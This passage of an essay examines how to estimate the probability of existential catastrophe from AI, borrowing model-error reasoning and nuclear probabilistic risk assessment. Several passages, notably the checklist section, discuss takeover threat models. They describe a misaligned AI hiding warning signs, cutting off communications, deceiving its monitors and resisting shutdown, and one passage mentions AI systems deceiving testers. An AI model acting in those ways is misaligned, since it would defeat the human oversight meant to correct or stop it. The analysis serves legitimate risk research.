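This holds in the survey data. The ordinary mean of the 5,000 results was about 9.7%. Multiplying the ordinary mean of the answers to each question, without random sampling, also gave 9.7%. The headline figure of 1.6% came from the same 5,000 results but used the geometric mean of the odds, an average that very low values pull down strongly. It was also sensitive to a few respondents, rising to about 7% when the author dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question.

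The random sampling did lower the mean, because it combined answers from different people. Another reader compared an optimist who gives all six steps 10% with a pessimist who gives them all 99%. Their totals are about one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. If a computer picks each step's answer from either person at random, the mean falls to 2.6%, because most of the combinations include at least one of the optimist's 10% answers. In the actual survey, multiplying each person's own six answers and then taking the mean gave about 17%, compared with 9.7% when answers from different people were mixed.

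Whether to keep each person's answers together or mix them with other people's depends on why one person's answers tend to be high or low together. If pessimists give high figures throughout because they think AI will be far more capable than people expect, their answers share a cause, and mixing them loses that information. If they are just gloomy by temperament, there is less reason to keep their answers together. Either way, the 17% is close to the 18.7% that the essay was meant to correct.

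The spread is still useful for deciding what to investigate. The author gives the example of buying a house that a bad electrician may have wired. If so, the house has a 50% chance of catching fire each year, and otherwise 1%. The average is enough to price a year's insurance, but the buyer would do better to find out who did the wiring. For AI, the survey suggested that it would be most informative to learn whether people could contain a system that was trying to take power. That question also accounted for most of the difference between self-described experts and other respondents.

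### Checking the result

The most revealing check is to redo the calculation so that the opposite outcome is the one that requires many steps. Suppose an estimator's chain of steps to catastrophe gives 5%, and a similarly detailed chain to survival gives 22.5%. Neither chain covers the remaining 72.5% of futures, so the estimator has to decide how those end. If four-fifths of them end well, the total risk is 19.5%, and if only half do, it is about 41%.

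Merging neighbouring steps also helps. Bentham's Bulldog gives each of two alignment stages a 70% chance of success, which implies a 91% chance that one kind of alignment or another succeeds. Anyone who finds 91% too high has to lower at least one of those estimates, even if each seemed reasonable alone. Writing the reasons beside each figure makes double counting easier to spot.

To find missing routes, the estimator can suppose that each step in turn fails and ask whether the outcome could happen anyway. Carlsmith assigns a 20% chance to nobody having strong incentives to build the dangerous systems. If people would build them anyway in half of those cases, and the later premises stayed as likely as before, his original estimate would rise from 5.1% to 5.8%. A gap in the chain may therefore matter less than a doubtful figure for one of its main steps.

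The estimator should also describe rescues and disasters in similar detail. Rescue by aliens has at least five conditions, starting with the aliens' existence, and giving each a 50% chance puts the rescue at about 3%. A disaster described only as "an AI escapes and then kills everyone" has two steps, so the same odds put it at 25%. Before comparing the two, the estimator should spell out what the AI would need to kill everyone, or judge the rescue in two steps as well.

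## Allowing for mistaken models and unlisted scenarios

A calculation can be free of errors and still rest on a wrong argument or an incomplete list of scenarios. An estimator can allow for model error, which is the chance that the argument or model is wrong. She can also set aside some probability for scenarios that nobody has described, called a catch-all. Either adjustment can greatly raise or lower an estimate.

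### When the argument may be wrong

Suppose a scientific report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound". The argument is either sound or unsound, so the total has two branches, just as it did for takeover and no takeover:

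P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in that case, then the second term is one in a million. That is a thousand times the figure in the report, so the report's figure hardly affects the total.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate from a statistical model that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers got the scrutiny that those in top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

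Ord and colleagues divide the possible mistakes into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory was wrong when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. The bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

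### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues applied their formula to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists had concluded in a safety report that there was no significant risk. They expected any black hole to evaporate at once. They also gave reasons why one that didn't evaporate would not destroy the Earth. One was that cosmic rays would already have made similar black holes inside dense stars, and those stars still exist.

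Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, the chance of disaster must be below 1,000 divided by 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety report has even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought nobody had given a good reason for a number that low. They called the figures illustrative and asked for more work on the safety case. The collider has since run for years without a disaster, but that would almost certainly have happened even if the risk had been one in a million.

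An earlier American collider ran for five years on a flawed safety argument. Physicists had reasoned that the Earth has survived constant, similar collisions caused by cosmic rays. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The conclusion held even though the original argument was unsound, so P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe when the safety argument is unsound, can also be tiny.

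### Doubting a very high estimate

One objection to the formula is that extra uncertainty could just as easily lower a risk as raise it. Ord and colleagues answer that if a report puts a risk at one in a billion, almost any other figure is higher. They add that doubt about the argument will pull an extremely high estimate down.

Suppose an estimator's argument for catastrophe implies a 99% risk. She is 80% confident that the argument is sound, and would put the risk at 30% if it weren't. Then

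P(X) = 0.99 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.852

Her estimate of the risk falls to about 85%, and the chance of survival rises from 1% to about 15%. Someone whose argument implies a 1% risk, and who has the same confidence in that argument and the same 30% fallback, ends up at 6.8%. A 1% chance of survival is as vulnerable to model error as a 1% chance of doom, so anyone who applies the correction only to reassuring arguments will overestimate the risk.

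The estimator could arrive at about 80% confidence by multiplying a 90% chance that the theory is adequate, a 90% chance that the model is adequate if the theory is, and a 99% chance that the arithmetic is correct. Even 99% may be too high for the arithmetic, given the errors in the published survival-story calculations.

The fallback of 30% is harder to justify. It should be the probability she would assign if she learned that her argument had a serious flaw but not what the flaw was. If the fallback were zero, her estimate would be 79%, and if it were 99%, her doubts about the argument would make no difference. Doubting an argument for a high estimate lowers that estimate only to the extent that the risk would be lower if the argument were wrong.

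*MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* criticizes skipping this question and reasoning directly from "nobody can predict this" to "it will probably be fine". It responds to a blogger who called existential risk from AI "a distant possibility, just like every other future". If every possible future is distant, then a future in which everything goes well is distant too.

### Rockets and surprises

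Yudkowsky argues that mistakes in his reasoning are unlikely to be good news. He accepted on a podcast in 2023 that he must be wrong about something, but said that this alone didn't make the problem easier. People building their first rocket will certainly get something wrong, but it would be surprising if their mistake made the rocket fly twice as high on half the fuel and steer more easily than they had feared. *Transcript Yudkowsky on Bankless follow up Q and A* also makes the more general point that an engineering problem doesn't go away just because it turns out weirder than expected, since nearly everything one might try still fails.

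*My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, whose writer puts the chance of doom at around 5%, criticises the rocket comparison. A reader who agreed explained that someone planning a rocket can miss solutions as well as problems. A planner might realise that the heat of re-entry will destroy the ship but not that engineers could invent better heat-resistant tiles, and would then be too pessimistic.

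Another reader defended Yudkowsky by saying that people rarely solve a technical problem by accident. Edison thought hard about which filament to use in a light bulb, and it still took decades for tungsten to replace his choice. But a solution overlooked today doesn't have to be found by accident, because other people may find it later by working on the problem. The defence is strongest if there is little time left to look.

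Real rockets have a better record than their reputation suggests. Day (2006), in *Our rockets always blow up*, counted the first attempt to reach orbit by each family of launch vehicles and found 25 successes, 2 partial successes and 21 failures. The Space Shuttle, which relied on heat-resistant tiles, succeeded on its first attempt. Its builders surely made mistakes too, but the design had enough margin to survive them. The builders could also test parts on the ground and learn from earlier rockets.

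For AI, the useful question is therefore how much harder the job becomes if developers can't first test a system of similar power. One commenter suggested that needing to get it right the first time would be manageable if it added 10% to the cost, but a problem if it doubled the cost.

An AI attempting its first takeover is in a similar position to the rocket builders. It would be doing something new while people tried to stop it, and most surprises might be bad for the AI. This is less reassuring if the AI can try again after failing.

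### Positive model violations

Yudkowsky leaves room for good surprises. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a group chat from September 2021, he said he saw no way out through hard work alone. He thought people could only hope for a "miracle", or "positive model violation", that proved some part of his picture of the world wrong, and prepare to use it.

A positive model violation, a good development that shows a model was wrong, can be more likely than the word "miracle" suggests. One reader used a lottery to distinguish it from good luck. Someone who buys a ticket and wins is lucky, but someone who wins without a ticket has shown that the lottery doesn't work as people thought. Similarly, it would be lucky if many AI researchers switched to safety work, but if advanced AI systems turned out to accept correction naturally, Yudkowsky's model of them would be wrong.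 Winning without a ticket has a negligible chance because people understand lotteries well. They understand AI much less well, so they should expect to find some mistakes in their models of it.

In a later discussion, Yudkowsky put the chance of being saved by a miracle at less than 10%. Much of his pessimism came from fearing that people wouldn't be ready to take advantage of one. He thought any technical breakthrough would take time to apply and would need a large project staffed by trustworthy people who could keep their results secret. Without such a project, a rival could build a dangerous system before the first group had made its own safe.

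His estimate therefore has two parts, which an estimator should keep separate: the chance that a sufficiently good surprise occurs, and the chance that people can use it if it does. If these are 40% and 20% (invented figures), the chance of rescue is 8%. An estimator who records only the 8% won't notice that doubling the second number through preparation would double the chance of rescue.

### Success or failure by default

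Langosco (2023), in *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, distinguishes tasks that succeed by default from tasks that fail by default. Flying an airliner is an example of the first kind, because accidents are rare and usually require several things to go wrong together. Writing an unfamiliar computer program is an example of the second. The program crashes on the first run, and fixing the first bug only reveals a second that would have crashed it anyway. Tasks that fail by default tend to be new or to involve a capable adversary, as in computer security. Langosco thinks that building advanced AI safely has both features.

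A poor understanding of a system can be a reason to expect more risk, so it doesn't by itself justify dismissing a high estimate as overconfident. Langosco compares the situation to a security engineer who thinks a company's system is almost certainly insecure. Telling the engineer, "You don't fully understand the system, so you might be wrong," would be no comfort, because a system is probably less secure if the people responsible for it don't understand it.

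Even so, Langosco describes reasoning that lowers an estimate of extinction risk from 99% to 90%. It starts from a model in which almost every imagined scenario ends in extinction. That model is almost certainly wrong somewhere, and most technical surprises would make things worse. But regulation might delay advanced AI by ten years, or researchers might find convincing evidence of misalignment early enough to change how people build it. Each of these scenarios is unlikely, but together they might have a 10% chance of saving humanity. Langosco thinks the exact size of the reduction is debatable.

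In Ord and colleagues' formula, P(A), the probability that the argument is sound, is close to zero here. The risk is still 90%, because almost all of the estimate comes from the fallback, the risk assumed if the argument is unsound. The other estimator reached a lower figure, 85%, even though she gave her argument an 80% chance of being sound. Saying "my model might be wrong" is therefore of little use without saying what the risk would be if it were.

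Several readers objected that Langosco had assumed what was in dispute. One compared the debate to an argument over a bomb made from a hypothetical chemical. Sceptics doubt that anyone could make or store the chemical, or that it would explode, but they don't claim that the bomb would be easy to defuse. If AI systems can't become powerful enough to take over, or don't pursue goals in the way the argument supposes, then the argument overstates the risk.

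### What would settle it

Both sides are partly right, because they have different mistakes in mind.

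## Deciding which unlikely scenarios to leave out

An estimator who looks for missed scenarios will soon find more than she can judge properly, so she has to leave some out. If she ignores every scenario below a cut-off, she may discard a lot of risk in total. Thirty separate disasters at 0.1% each add up to about 3%, and a cut-off of 0.2% would remove all thirty. She could also lose a large scenario by dividing it up. If engineered pandemics account for 3% of the risk, listing them separately for thirty pathogens makes each entry look negligible.

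A cut-off therefore has to limit the total probability of the scenarios left out, as well as the probability of each one. Nuclear engineers have dealt with this problem for fifty years because a reactor has far more possible accidents than anyone can study in detail.

### Event trees

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees, which are both part of a method called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). A fault tree starts from a disaster and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from something going wrong and works forwards, branching wherever a safety system or an operator could succeed or fail.

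Suppose a reactor loses outside power once in a hundred years. A backup generator should then start, but 1 time in 20 it doesn't. Operators can still connect a portable pump, but 1 time in 10 they don't connect it soon enough. This example, which uses invented figures, has three branches.

| Generator | Portable pump | Result | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | Not needed | Safe | 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.95% |
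| Fails | Connected in time | Safe | 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045% |
| Fails | Not connected in time | Core damage | 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005% |

The chance of core damage is 1 in 20,000 per year. An engineer who left out the generator and the pump would estimate 1 in 100, which is 200 times too high. Reactor safety analysts have therefore included rescues in the calculation from the start. A 2020 guide from the NRC has them follow each accident until it ends in successful mitigation or core damage, taking account of both equipment and operators.

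### How much can go

*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) sets out a rule for dropping small accident sequences. Each dropped sequence should contribute less than 1% of the total risk, and all the dropped sequences together less than 5%. If together they exceed 5%, the analyst has to lower the limit for single sequences, so nobody can get around the rule by splitting an accident into smaller pieces.

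Suppose the risk of existential catastrophe from AI, counting every scenario, is 12%. The estimator could then leave out a scenario that contributed less than 0.12 percentage points, as long as all the omitted scenarios together contributed less than 0.6 points. Thirty scenarios at 0.1 points each are all under the first limit, but they add up to 3 points, five times the second limit. The estimator could leave out only five of them.

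The rule seems circular, because the estimator needs the total before she can decide what to leave out. The NRC's answer is to lower the cut-off until the total stops changing much. If a cut-off of 1% gives a total risk of 8%, 0.1% gives 11.5%, and both 0.01% and 0.001% give 11.9%, she can stop at 0.01%. This works well for reactors because a computer generates the combinations of failures, so a lower cut-off brings in more of them. An estimator of AI risk has to think of the extra scenarios herself. Her total may stop changing only because she has run out of ideas, so the catch-all has to cover the scenarios she couldn't think of.

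The exact percentages are conventions. Cepin (2005), in *Analysis of truncation limit in probabilistic safety assessment*, proposed a method that sets stricter limits than the guidance of the time. The probability of an AI scenario could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so even 5% is more precision than anyone can achieve. The limits are still useful for showing when an estimator has left out a quarter of her own estimate.

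An estimator can stop studying a scenario in detail without dropping its probability from the total. In fire assessments of nuclear plants, analysts set aside areas that contribute little risk, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has them add that risk back into the final total. She could likewise replace thirty small AI disasters with a single entry for their combined probability.

Analysts can leave out some scenarios without doing a calculation. Drouin and colleagues give the example of an avalanche in the middle of a desert, and they allow analysts to drop a hazard that another entry already includes. For AI, an estimate of the risk by 2050 can leave out rescue by aliens, who are probably too far away to help in time. It can also leave out any single virus attack if engineered pandemics are already on the list.

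Ruling out the most extreme version of a scenario doesn't rule out milder ones. Drouin and colleagues warn that the largest possible flood may be rare enough to ignore when assessing a plant's safety, while a once-a-century flood could still endanger it. Similarly, someone who dismisses a thousand-year worldwide ban on AI research still has to consider a ten-year pause, which is much easier to achieve and might give safety researchers enough time.

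A pessimist using the nuclear rule should measure the scenarios she drops against the chance of survival, because that is the less likely outcome in her estimate. Engineers measure what they drop against the risk because core damage is always the rare outcome for a reactor. If an estimator who puts the risk from AI at 95% did the same, the 5% limit would be 4.75 percentage points, and she could discard almost the entire 5% chance of survival.

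### When a rescue earns credit

Nuclear analysts can't leave out an accident just because someone might step in and stop it. Drouin and colleagues require them to estimate how likely the intervention is to succeed and apply the usual limits to the result.

The intervention also has to be realistic. Under 2005 guidance from the NRC, an analyst who wants to count a recovery action has to consider whether:

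- operators would get a clear warning early enough
- they would have time to work out what was wrong and fix it
- enough people would be available
- a written procedure covers the action, and the crew has trained for it
- they could reach the equipment safely, and it would still work after everything else that had failed.

If any of these is missing, analysts generally give the action no credit, although they can make an exception for a simple, familiar action. The guidance also rules out "heroic" actions, such as entering an area with extreme radiation.

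A second rescue attempt usually deserves less credit than the first, because the first may have used up time and people. NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) adds that several spare pumps don't help if they all need the same hose and it breaks. People also find it hard to abandon their first idea of what is happening. In the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, a relief valve stayed open for a long time despite new signs of trouble and the arrival of new staff.

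When failures are linked like this, multiplying their separate rates can make them look far too unlikely to happen together. Four actions that each fail 1 time in 1,000 would appear to fail together only once in a trillion. The 2005 guidance suggests that analysts normally not put the combined chance of all the human failures in one accident below about 1 in 100,000, because something as ordinary as a heart attack could defeat several safeguards at once.

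Rescues have to meet these conditions partly because a recovery needs several things to be in place, while a failure may need only one thing to break. The accident may also remove the means of recovery. After a large earthquake, for example, the NRC considers it highly unlikely that the plant will quickly regain power from outside, so analysts can often leave that rescue out. A regulator that gives a rescue too much credit may also approve a dangerous plant, whereas giving it too little usually just makes the plant more expensive.

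The last reason concerns how harmful a mistake would be, so it doesn't make the rescue less likely. A regulator may sensibly give no credit to an untrained crew with a 10% chance of success, but an estimate of the probability of disaster should still include that 10%.

When the NRC reviews a real incident, its analysts take the failures that occurred as given but treat the successes as things that could have gone wrong. For example, if a worker reached a leaking pump just before it destroyed itself, they estimate how likely the worker was to arrive too late. This is a good way to find out how close an incident came to disaster, but it would make a poor forecast because the same failures may not happen next time.

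### Pessimistic and realistic figures

Drouin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of analysis. A bounding analysis assumes the worst credible outcome and the highest credible likelihood, for instance that nobody puts out a fire and it destroys everything in the room. A conservative analysis is less extreme but still gives a higher risk than the analyst's best estimate. A realistic analysis aims for the best estimate.

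Pessimistic assumptions are useful for deciding what to drop, because an accident that is negligible even under those assumptions needs no further study. But they distort the final total if they stay in it. Suppose one AI disaster has a realistic probability of 1%, and another has a realistic probability of 0.2% but appears in the estimate at its upper limit of 2%. The total is then 3% instead of 1.2%, and the less likely disaster looks twice as likely as the other. Drouin and colleagues warn that this kind of pessimism can hide the real sources of risk. Fire assessments, for example, often leave out some of the systems that could prevent damage, so fires can look worse than accidents that analysts have studied more carefully.

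Small amounts of pessimism also multiply. If an estimator doubles the probability of each of five steps as a precaution, the result is 32 times too high. Yet figures that look pessimistic can also lead an analyst to leave out a real danger. The 2005 guidance describes an analyst who cautiously gives four human errors a 10% chance each and multiplies them to get 1 in 10,000. If the errors share a cause, the true figure could be far higher, but the analyst may already have left the accident out because the estimate fell below the cut-off.

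Jackson and colleagues suggest that the right approach depends on how people will use the result. Deciding whether an AI system has crossed a danger threshold may call for pessimistic assumptions and an upper bound, while choosing between safety measures may need only rough figures. A personal P(doom) should be realistic because it is meant to express what someone believes. Anyone who wants to be cautious can give a second, higher figure and label it as an upper bound.

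### How far this carries over to AI

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain why engineers can't apply the nuclear method to AI unchanged. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and circuit breakers, look up how often each fails, and combine the results, but they can't divide a modern AI system into parts with known failure rates. The system might also find new ways to fail by itself. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing AI to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

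This version of PRA keeps the structure but requires less precision. Assessors give each risk a broad range of probabilities, such as one spanning a factor of ten, instead of a single number. They work through a system's capabilities, its knowledge, the actions open to it and the parts of society it could affect, so that they don't examine only the best-known dangers. They trace each path to harm forwards from the system and backwards from the damage, and write down every assumption.

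The cut-off is harder to apply when probabilities are given as bands. If thirty disasters each have a probability between 0.01% and 0.1%, together they contribute between 0.3 and 3 percentage points, a range that includes the 0.6-point limit from the earlier example. The safe choice is to use the top of each band when deciding what to drop. The search is also one-sided because its purpose is to find hazards. An estimator could use the same categories to look for rescues by asking how an AI system might use each capability to stop a catastrophe.

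Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, see incomplete coverage as a basic problem. Nobody has an objective test for when a set of AI scenarios is sufficient, and many current models may give only a lower bound on the risk because they leave out so many scenarios. Their estimates are lower bounds, however, only if the missing scenarios are mostly harmful. Drouin and colleagues note that reactor models often leave out some of the ways an accident could end safely, which tends to overstate the risk. A model that leaves out both harmful and safe outcomes gives neither a lower nor an upper bound.

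Links between steps are also harder to deal with in larger models, because five uncertain quantities form 10 pairs that might be related, and ten form 45. Most current models treat these quantities as independent, but Jackson and colleagues point out that an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. The same applies to rescues, since an AI that can deceive the people monitoring it may also be able to stop them from switching it off.

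The nuclear conditions for recovery make a useful checklist for rescues that depend on people.

| Condition | Question for people trying to stop a takeover |
|---|---|
| Warning | Would they notice before the AI was too strong to stop? |
| Time | Could they agree on what was happening and act within hours or days? |
| People | Could they reach someone with the authority to shut down the computers, in every country involved? |
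| Procedure and training | Does a plan exist, and has anyone practised it? |
| Equipment | Would the shutdown still work if the AI controlled the network? |

These conditions are harder to meet for AI than for a reactor, because a misaligned AI might deliberately obstruct its operators by hiding the warning signs, acting quickly and cutting off communications. However, people could work on each condition now, and a government that had rehearsed a shutdown would deserve more credit than one that hadn't.

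The checklist doesn't fit other rescues that don't depend on human action. If a misaligned AI spares people because it cares about them slightly, nobody has to notice anything, follow a procedure or be trained. The AI's motive is more like a reactor's containment building than an action by the operators. The relevant evidence is about whether AI systems would have that motive and whether it would last.

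### Recovery after a catastrophe

Some rescues prevent a catastrophe, and others keep one from becoming permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki give the second kind its own term in their formula. If p is the probability that AI causes a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and Q is the probability that people then avoid extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, the risk on that branch is

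p(1 − Q)

With a p of 10% and a Q of 70%, the risk from this branch is 3%. If Q were 90%, it would be 1%. Leaving Q out amounts to setting it to zero, which would give 10%. The total must also include the risk from the other branch, where no such catastrophe comes first.

Q is easy to overestimate because it requires avoiding all three outcomes. Suppose that, after a catastrophe, people have a 95% chance of avoiding extinction, an 80% chance of avoiding irreversible collapse, and a 75% chance of avoiding permanent disempowerment. If the three are independent, Q is 57%. Depending on how they overlap, Q could be from 50% to 75%. Someone who thinks only about whether a few people would survive in remote places might put Q at 95%.

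Separating p from Q also helps prevent double counting. A shutdown that averts a catastrophe lowers p, while stored food or a surviving government that helps people rebuild raises Q.

Q can fall even when existential risk falls too. Suppose that 10 in every 100 futures contain a catastrophe, and people recover in 7 of them. A new safety measure prevents 5 of the recoverable catastrophes and 1 of the others. Of the 4 that remain, people recover from 2, so Q falls from 70% to 50%, while existential risk falls from 3% to 2%. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, people therefore have to look at p and Q together. They also stress that the formula only organizes the estimates and doesn't supply the numbers.

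### Screening both lists

An estimator can adapt these rules to disasters and rescues as follows:

1. Fix the outcome and the period. Merge scenarios that differ only in detail, so that splitting can't make them look small.
2. Remove anything that can't happen within the period or that another entry already covers, and write down the reason.
3. Give each remaining scenario a rough upper limit, and convert it into the largest change it could make to the final estimate, in percentage points. For a rescue, multiply its highest plausible chance of success by the risk that it could reduce. Generous figures are the cautious choice for rescues too at this stage, because the aim is to avoid dropping anything important.
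4. Take the probability of catastrophe or of survival, whichever is smaller. Set aside the smallest scenarios, as long as each could change the estimate by less than 1% of that figure and all those on the same side together by less than 5%. Test disasters and rescues separately, since the numbers are too rough to assume that they cancel out.
5. Study the scenarios that remain, using realistic figures and similar detail on both sides.
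6. Add back a realistic total for everything set aside on each side. If the estimate has changed much, repeat the test.

Suppose an estimator has a provisional risk of 12% and a list of twenty unlikely rescues, each of which would work in at most 0.5% of the futures headed for catastrophe. Each rescue could lower her estimate by up to 0.06 percentage points. She can leave out a rescue if its possible effect is below 0.12 points and the total for all the rescues she leaves out is below 0.6 points, so she can leave out nine. Someone with a provisional risk of 88% has the same limits, because they depend on the less likely outcome, which for him is survival at 12%. But each rescue could lower his estimate by up to 0.44 points, so he has to study all twenty.

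## What equal treatment of good and bad scenarios requires

The screening steps treat disasters and rescues alike by testing them against the same limits. But "treat both sides alike" could mean at least four things:

- Equal search: spend as much effort looking for unlikely rescues as for unlikely disasters.
- Equal standards: judge the evidence for both kinds of scenario in the same way.
- Equal odds: give a scenario and its mirror scenario the same probability.
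- Equal weight: when deciding what to do, let a rescue count for as much as a disaster of the same probability.

An estimator can accept some of these forms of equal treatment and reject others. The rules of probability require only equal standards. Justifying equal search or equal odds requires a further assumption about the world, and justifying equal weight requires one about values.

### What the rules of probability settle

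After a takeover, people either suffer an existential catastrophe or they don't, so the two conditional probabilities add up to 100%. An estimator who gives catastrophe 95% has given all the ways of escaping it a combined 5%, even if she hasn't thought of any. If she overlooks a rescue that should get 3%, she adds that 3% to catastrophe, as happened when the small probability tree lost its row for people winning back control. Overlooking a disaster adds its probability to safety in the same way, so leaving a scenario out of an estimate is never neutral.

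A broad category on the list doesn't solve this. Dung points out that "oversight" might logically include a stalemate between rival AI systems, but the figure for oversight accounts for a stalemate only if the estimator considered that possibility when choosing the figure.

Under Bayes' rule, evidence for good and bad scenarios has to meet the same standard. Suppose researchers publish a result that is three times as likely if misaligned AIs would care slightly about people as if they wouldn't care at all. Someone who gave slight care a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, should now have odds of 3 to 4, or about 43%, and her probability that such AIs wouldn't care at all should fall from 80% to 57%. If she stays at 20% because she thinks good news needs stronger proof, she is treating the result as if it were no evidence. Dung similarly argues that, in the debate as a whole, neither doom nor survival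 is the default view that stands until someone disproves it.

Applying the same standards to good and bad scenarios can still lead to very different probabilities. People have seen AI systems deceive their testers, but nobody has seen an alien, so the evidence supports a much higher probability that an AI will hide its plans than that aliens will rescue humanity.

Spending equal time searching for good and bad scenarios is harder to justify. Overlooked disasters distort a low risk estimate more than overlooked rescues do, and the reverse is true of a high estimate. An estimator who doesn't know which kind she has missed more of should therefore spend most of her time looking for disasters if her estimate is low, and for rescues if it is high. She should still spend some time on both, because the first hour of looking often turns up the largest scenarios.

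Whether to give good and bad scenarios equal weight is a question about what people should do, so probability can't settle it. The philosopher Hans Jonas proposed that people should heed predictions of doom more than predictions of bliss. In *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, Rendall (2017) reads this as a rule about how to act, which can hold even when the reasons for hope are stronger than the reasons for fear. In *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, Turner and Hartzell (2004) complain that Jonas never says how much more people should heed predictions of doom.

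Someone who follows Jonas can give a rescue and a disaster 3% each and then plan mainly for the disaster. But if she lowers the rescue to 1% to be careful, her estimate no longer matches what she believes.

### What equal odds do to an estimate

Write T for the probability of a takeover, and assume that a takeover ends in existential catastrophe unless something averts it. Write r for the chance of a rescue if there is a takeover, and h for the chance of an existential catastrophe by some other route if there isn't. Then

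P = T(1 − r) + (1 − T)h

If equal odds are right, r and h are the same number. Call it e, and the formula becomes

P = T + e(1 − 2T)

The table shows the result for two values of e.

| Takeover probability | Estimate if e is 2% | Estimate if e is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.9% | 11.6% |
| 10% | 11.6% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 88.4% | 82% |
| 99% | 97.0% | 89.2% |

With e at 2%, an estimate of 2% nearly doubles, an estimate of 50% stays the same, and an estimate of 90% falls slightly. The effect depends on how many futures each kind of scenario can change. If takeover has a 2% chance, 200 out of 10,000 futures are doomed and 9,800 are safe. Rescues save 4 of the doomed futures and disasters ruin 196 of the safe ones, leaving 392 catastrophes, or about 3.9%.

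Subtracting one half from both sides shows where the estimate is heading:

P − ½ = (1 − 2e)(T − ½)

Equal odds move the starting estimate toward 50% by a fixed share, 2e, of the distance between them. For the two people who listed thirty disasters and thirty rescues, e was 15%, so combining their lists moved the estimate 30% of the way to 50%, from 10% to 22%. If e were 50%, the final estimate would be 50% regardless of the main argument.

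The same formula can be written as

P = (1 − 2e)T + 2e × ½

This is the calculation for model error, with a 2e chance that the main argument is wrong and a fallback estimate of 50%. Someone who adopts equal odds is therefore claiming that catastrophe is as likely as not if her main argument fails. That is a substantial claim, and in many cases it is unreasonable. For example, a physicist who considered the Large Hadron Collider safe, but assigned a 2% chance each to unforeseen rescues and unforeseen disasters, would have put the chance of it destroying the Earth at about 2%.

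Unlikely rescues and disasters offset each other when Tr = (1 − T)h, where T is the probability of takeover, r is the chance of a rescue in a doomed future, and h is the chance of a disaster in a safe one. If T is 2%, the rescue has to be 49 times as likely in a doomed future as the disaster is in a safe one. If T is 90%, the disaster has to be nine times as likely as the rescue. Equal treatment can therefore mean giving rescues and disasters the same chance within their own group of futures, or the same share of all futures. Probability theory doesn't require either one. The claim that unlikely rescues and disasters "cancel out" requires the same share of all futures, and the further T is from 50%, the more unequal r and h have to be.

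The pull towards one half matters less when comparing policies. If a policy would cut the takeover probability from 20% to 10%, adding good and bad unlikely scenarios at 2% each changes those estimates to 21.2% and 11.6%. The policy's estimated benefit falls only from 10 percentage points to 9.6.

### Do remote possibilities cancel?

The strangest scenarios would be much easier to handle if every remote good possibility had an equal and opposite bad one. This idea has a long history in debates over Pascal's wager, a seventeenth-century argument for believing in God. In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Hájek and Jackson present the wager in terms of expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding the products. If God rewards believers with infinite happiness, then any chance above zero that God exists gives belief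 an infinite expected value. Disbelief can offer only finite benefits, so its expected value is lower.

The many-gods objection to Pascal's wager is that it leaves out other possible gods. Diderot remarked that an imam could reason the same way. A god might also save only sceptics or, like the "perverse master" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, punish people for betting on him. If any such god has a probability above zero, disbelief also has infinite expected value, and the wager no longer favours belief.

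Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, thinks this version of the objection proves too much. He imagines an urn with a million marbles, of which one is white. One lottery ticket wins if you draw a black marble, and another wins if you draw the white one. If the prize is infinite, both tickets have the same infinite expected value, yet being indifferent between them would be absurd. Similarly, Hájek and Jackson describe how tossing a coin to decide whether to believe has the same expected value as believing. Infinite stakes make the probabilities irrelevant, so Duncan recommends using an enormous finite value instead.

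Call that value H. The advantage of believing over not believing then comes to roughly

H × (probability of a god who favours believers − probability of a god who favours sceptics)

An opposite god now cancels the Christian god only if the two are equally likely, and people have to argue about that on the evidence. Duncan does so, and concludes that a responsible person shouldn't consider the Christian god more likely, partly because of doubts about the New Testament's reliability.

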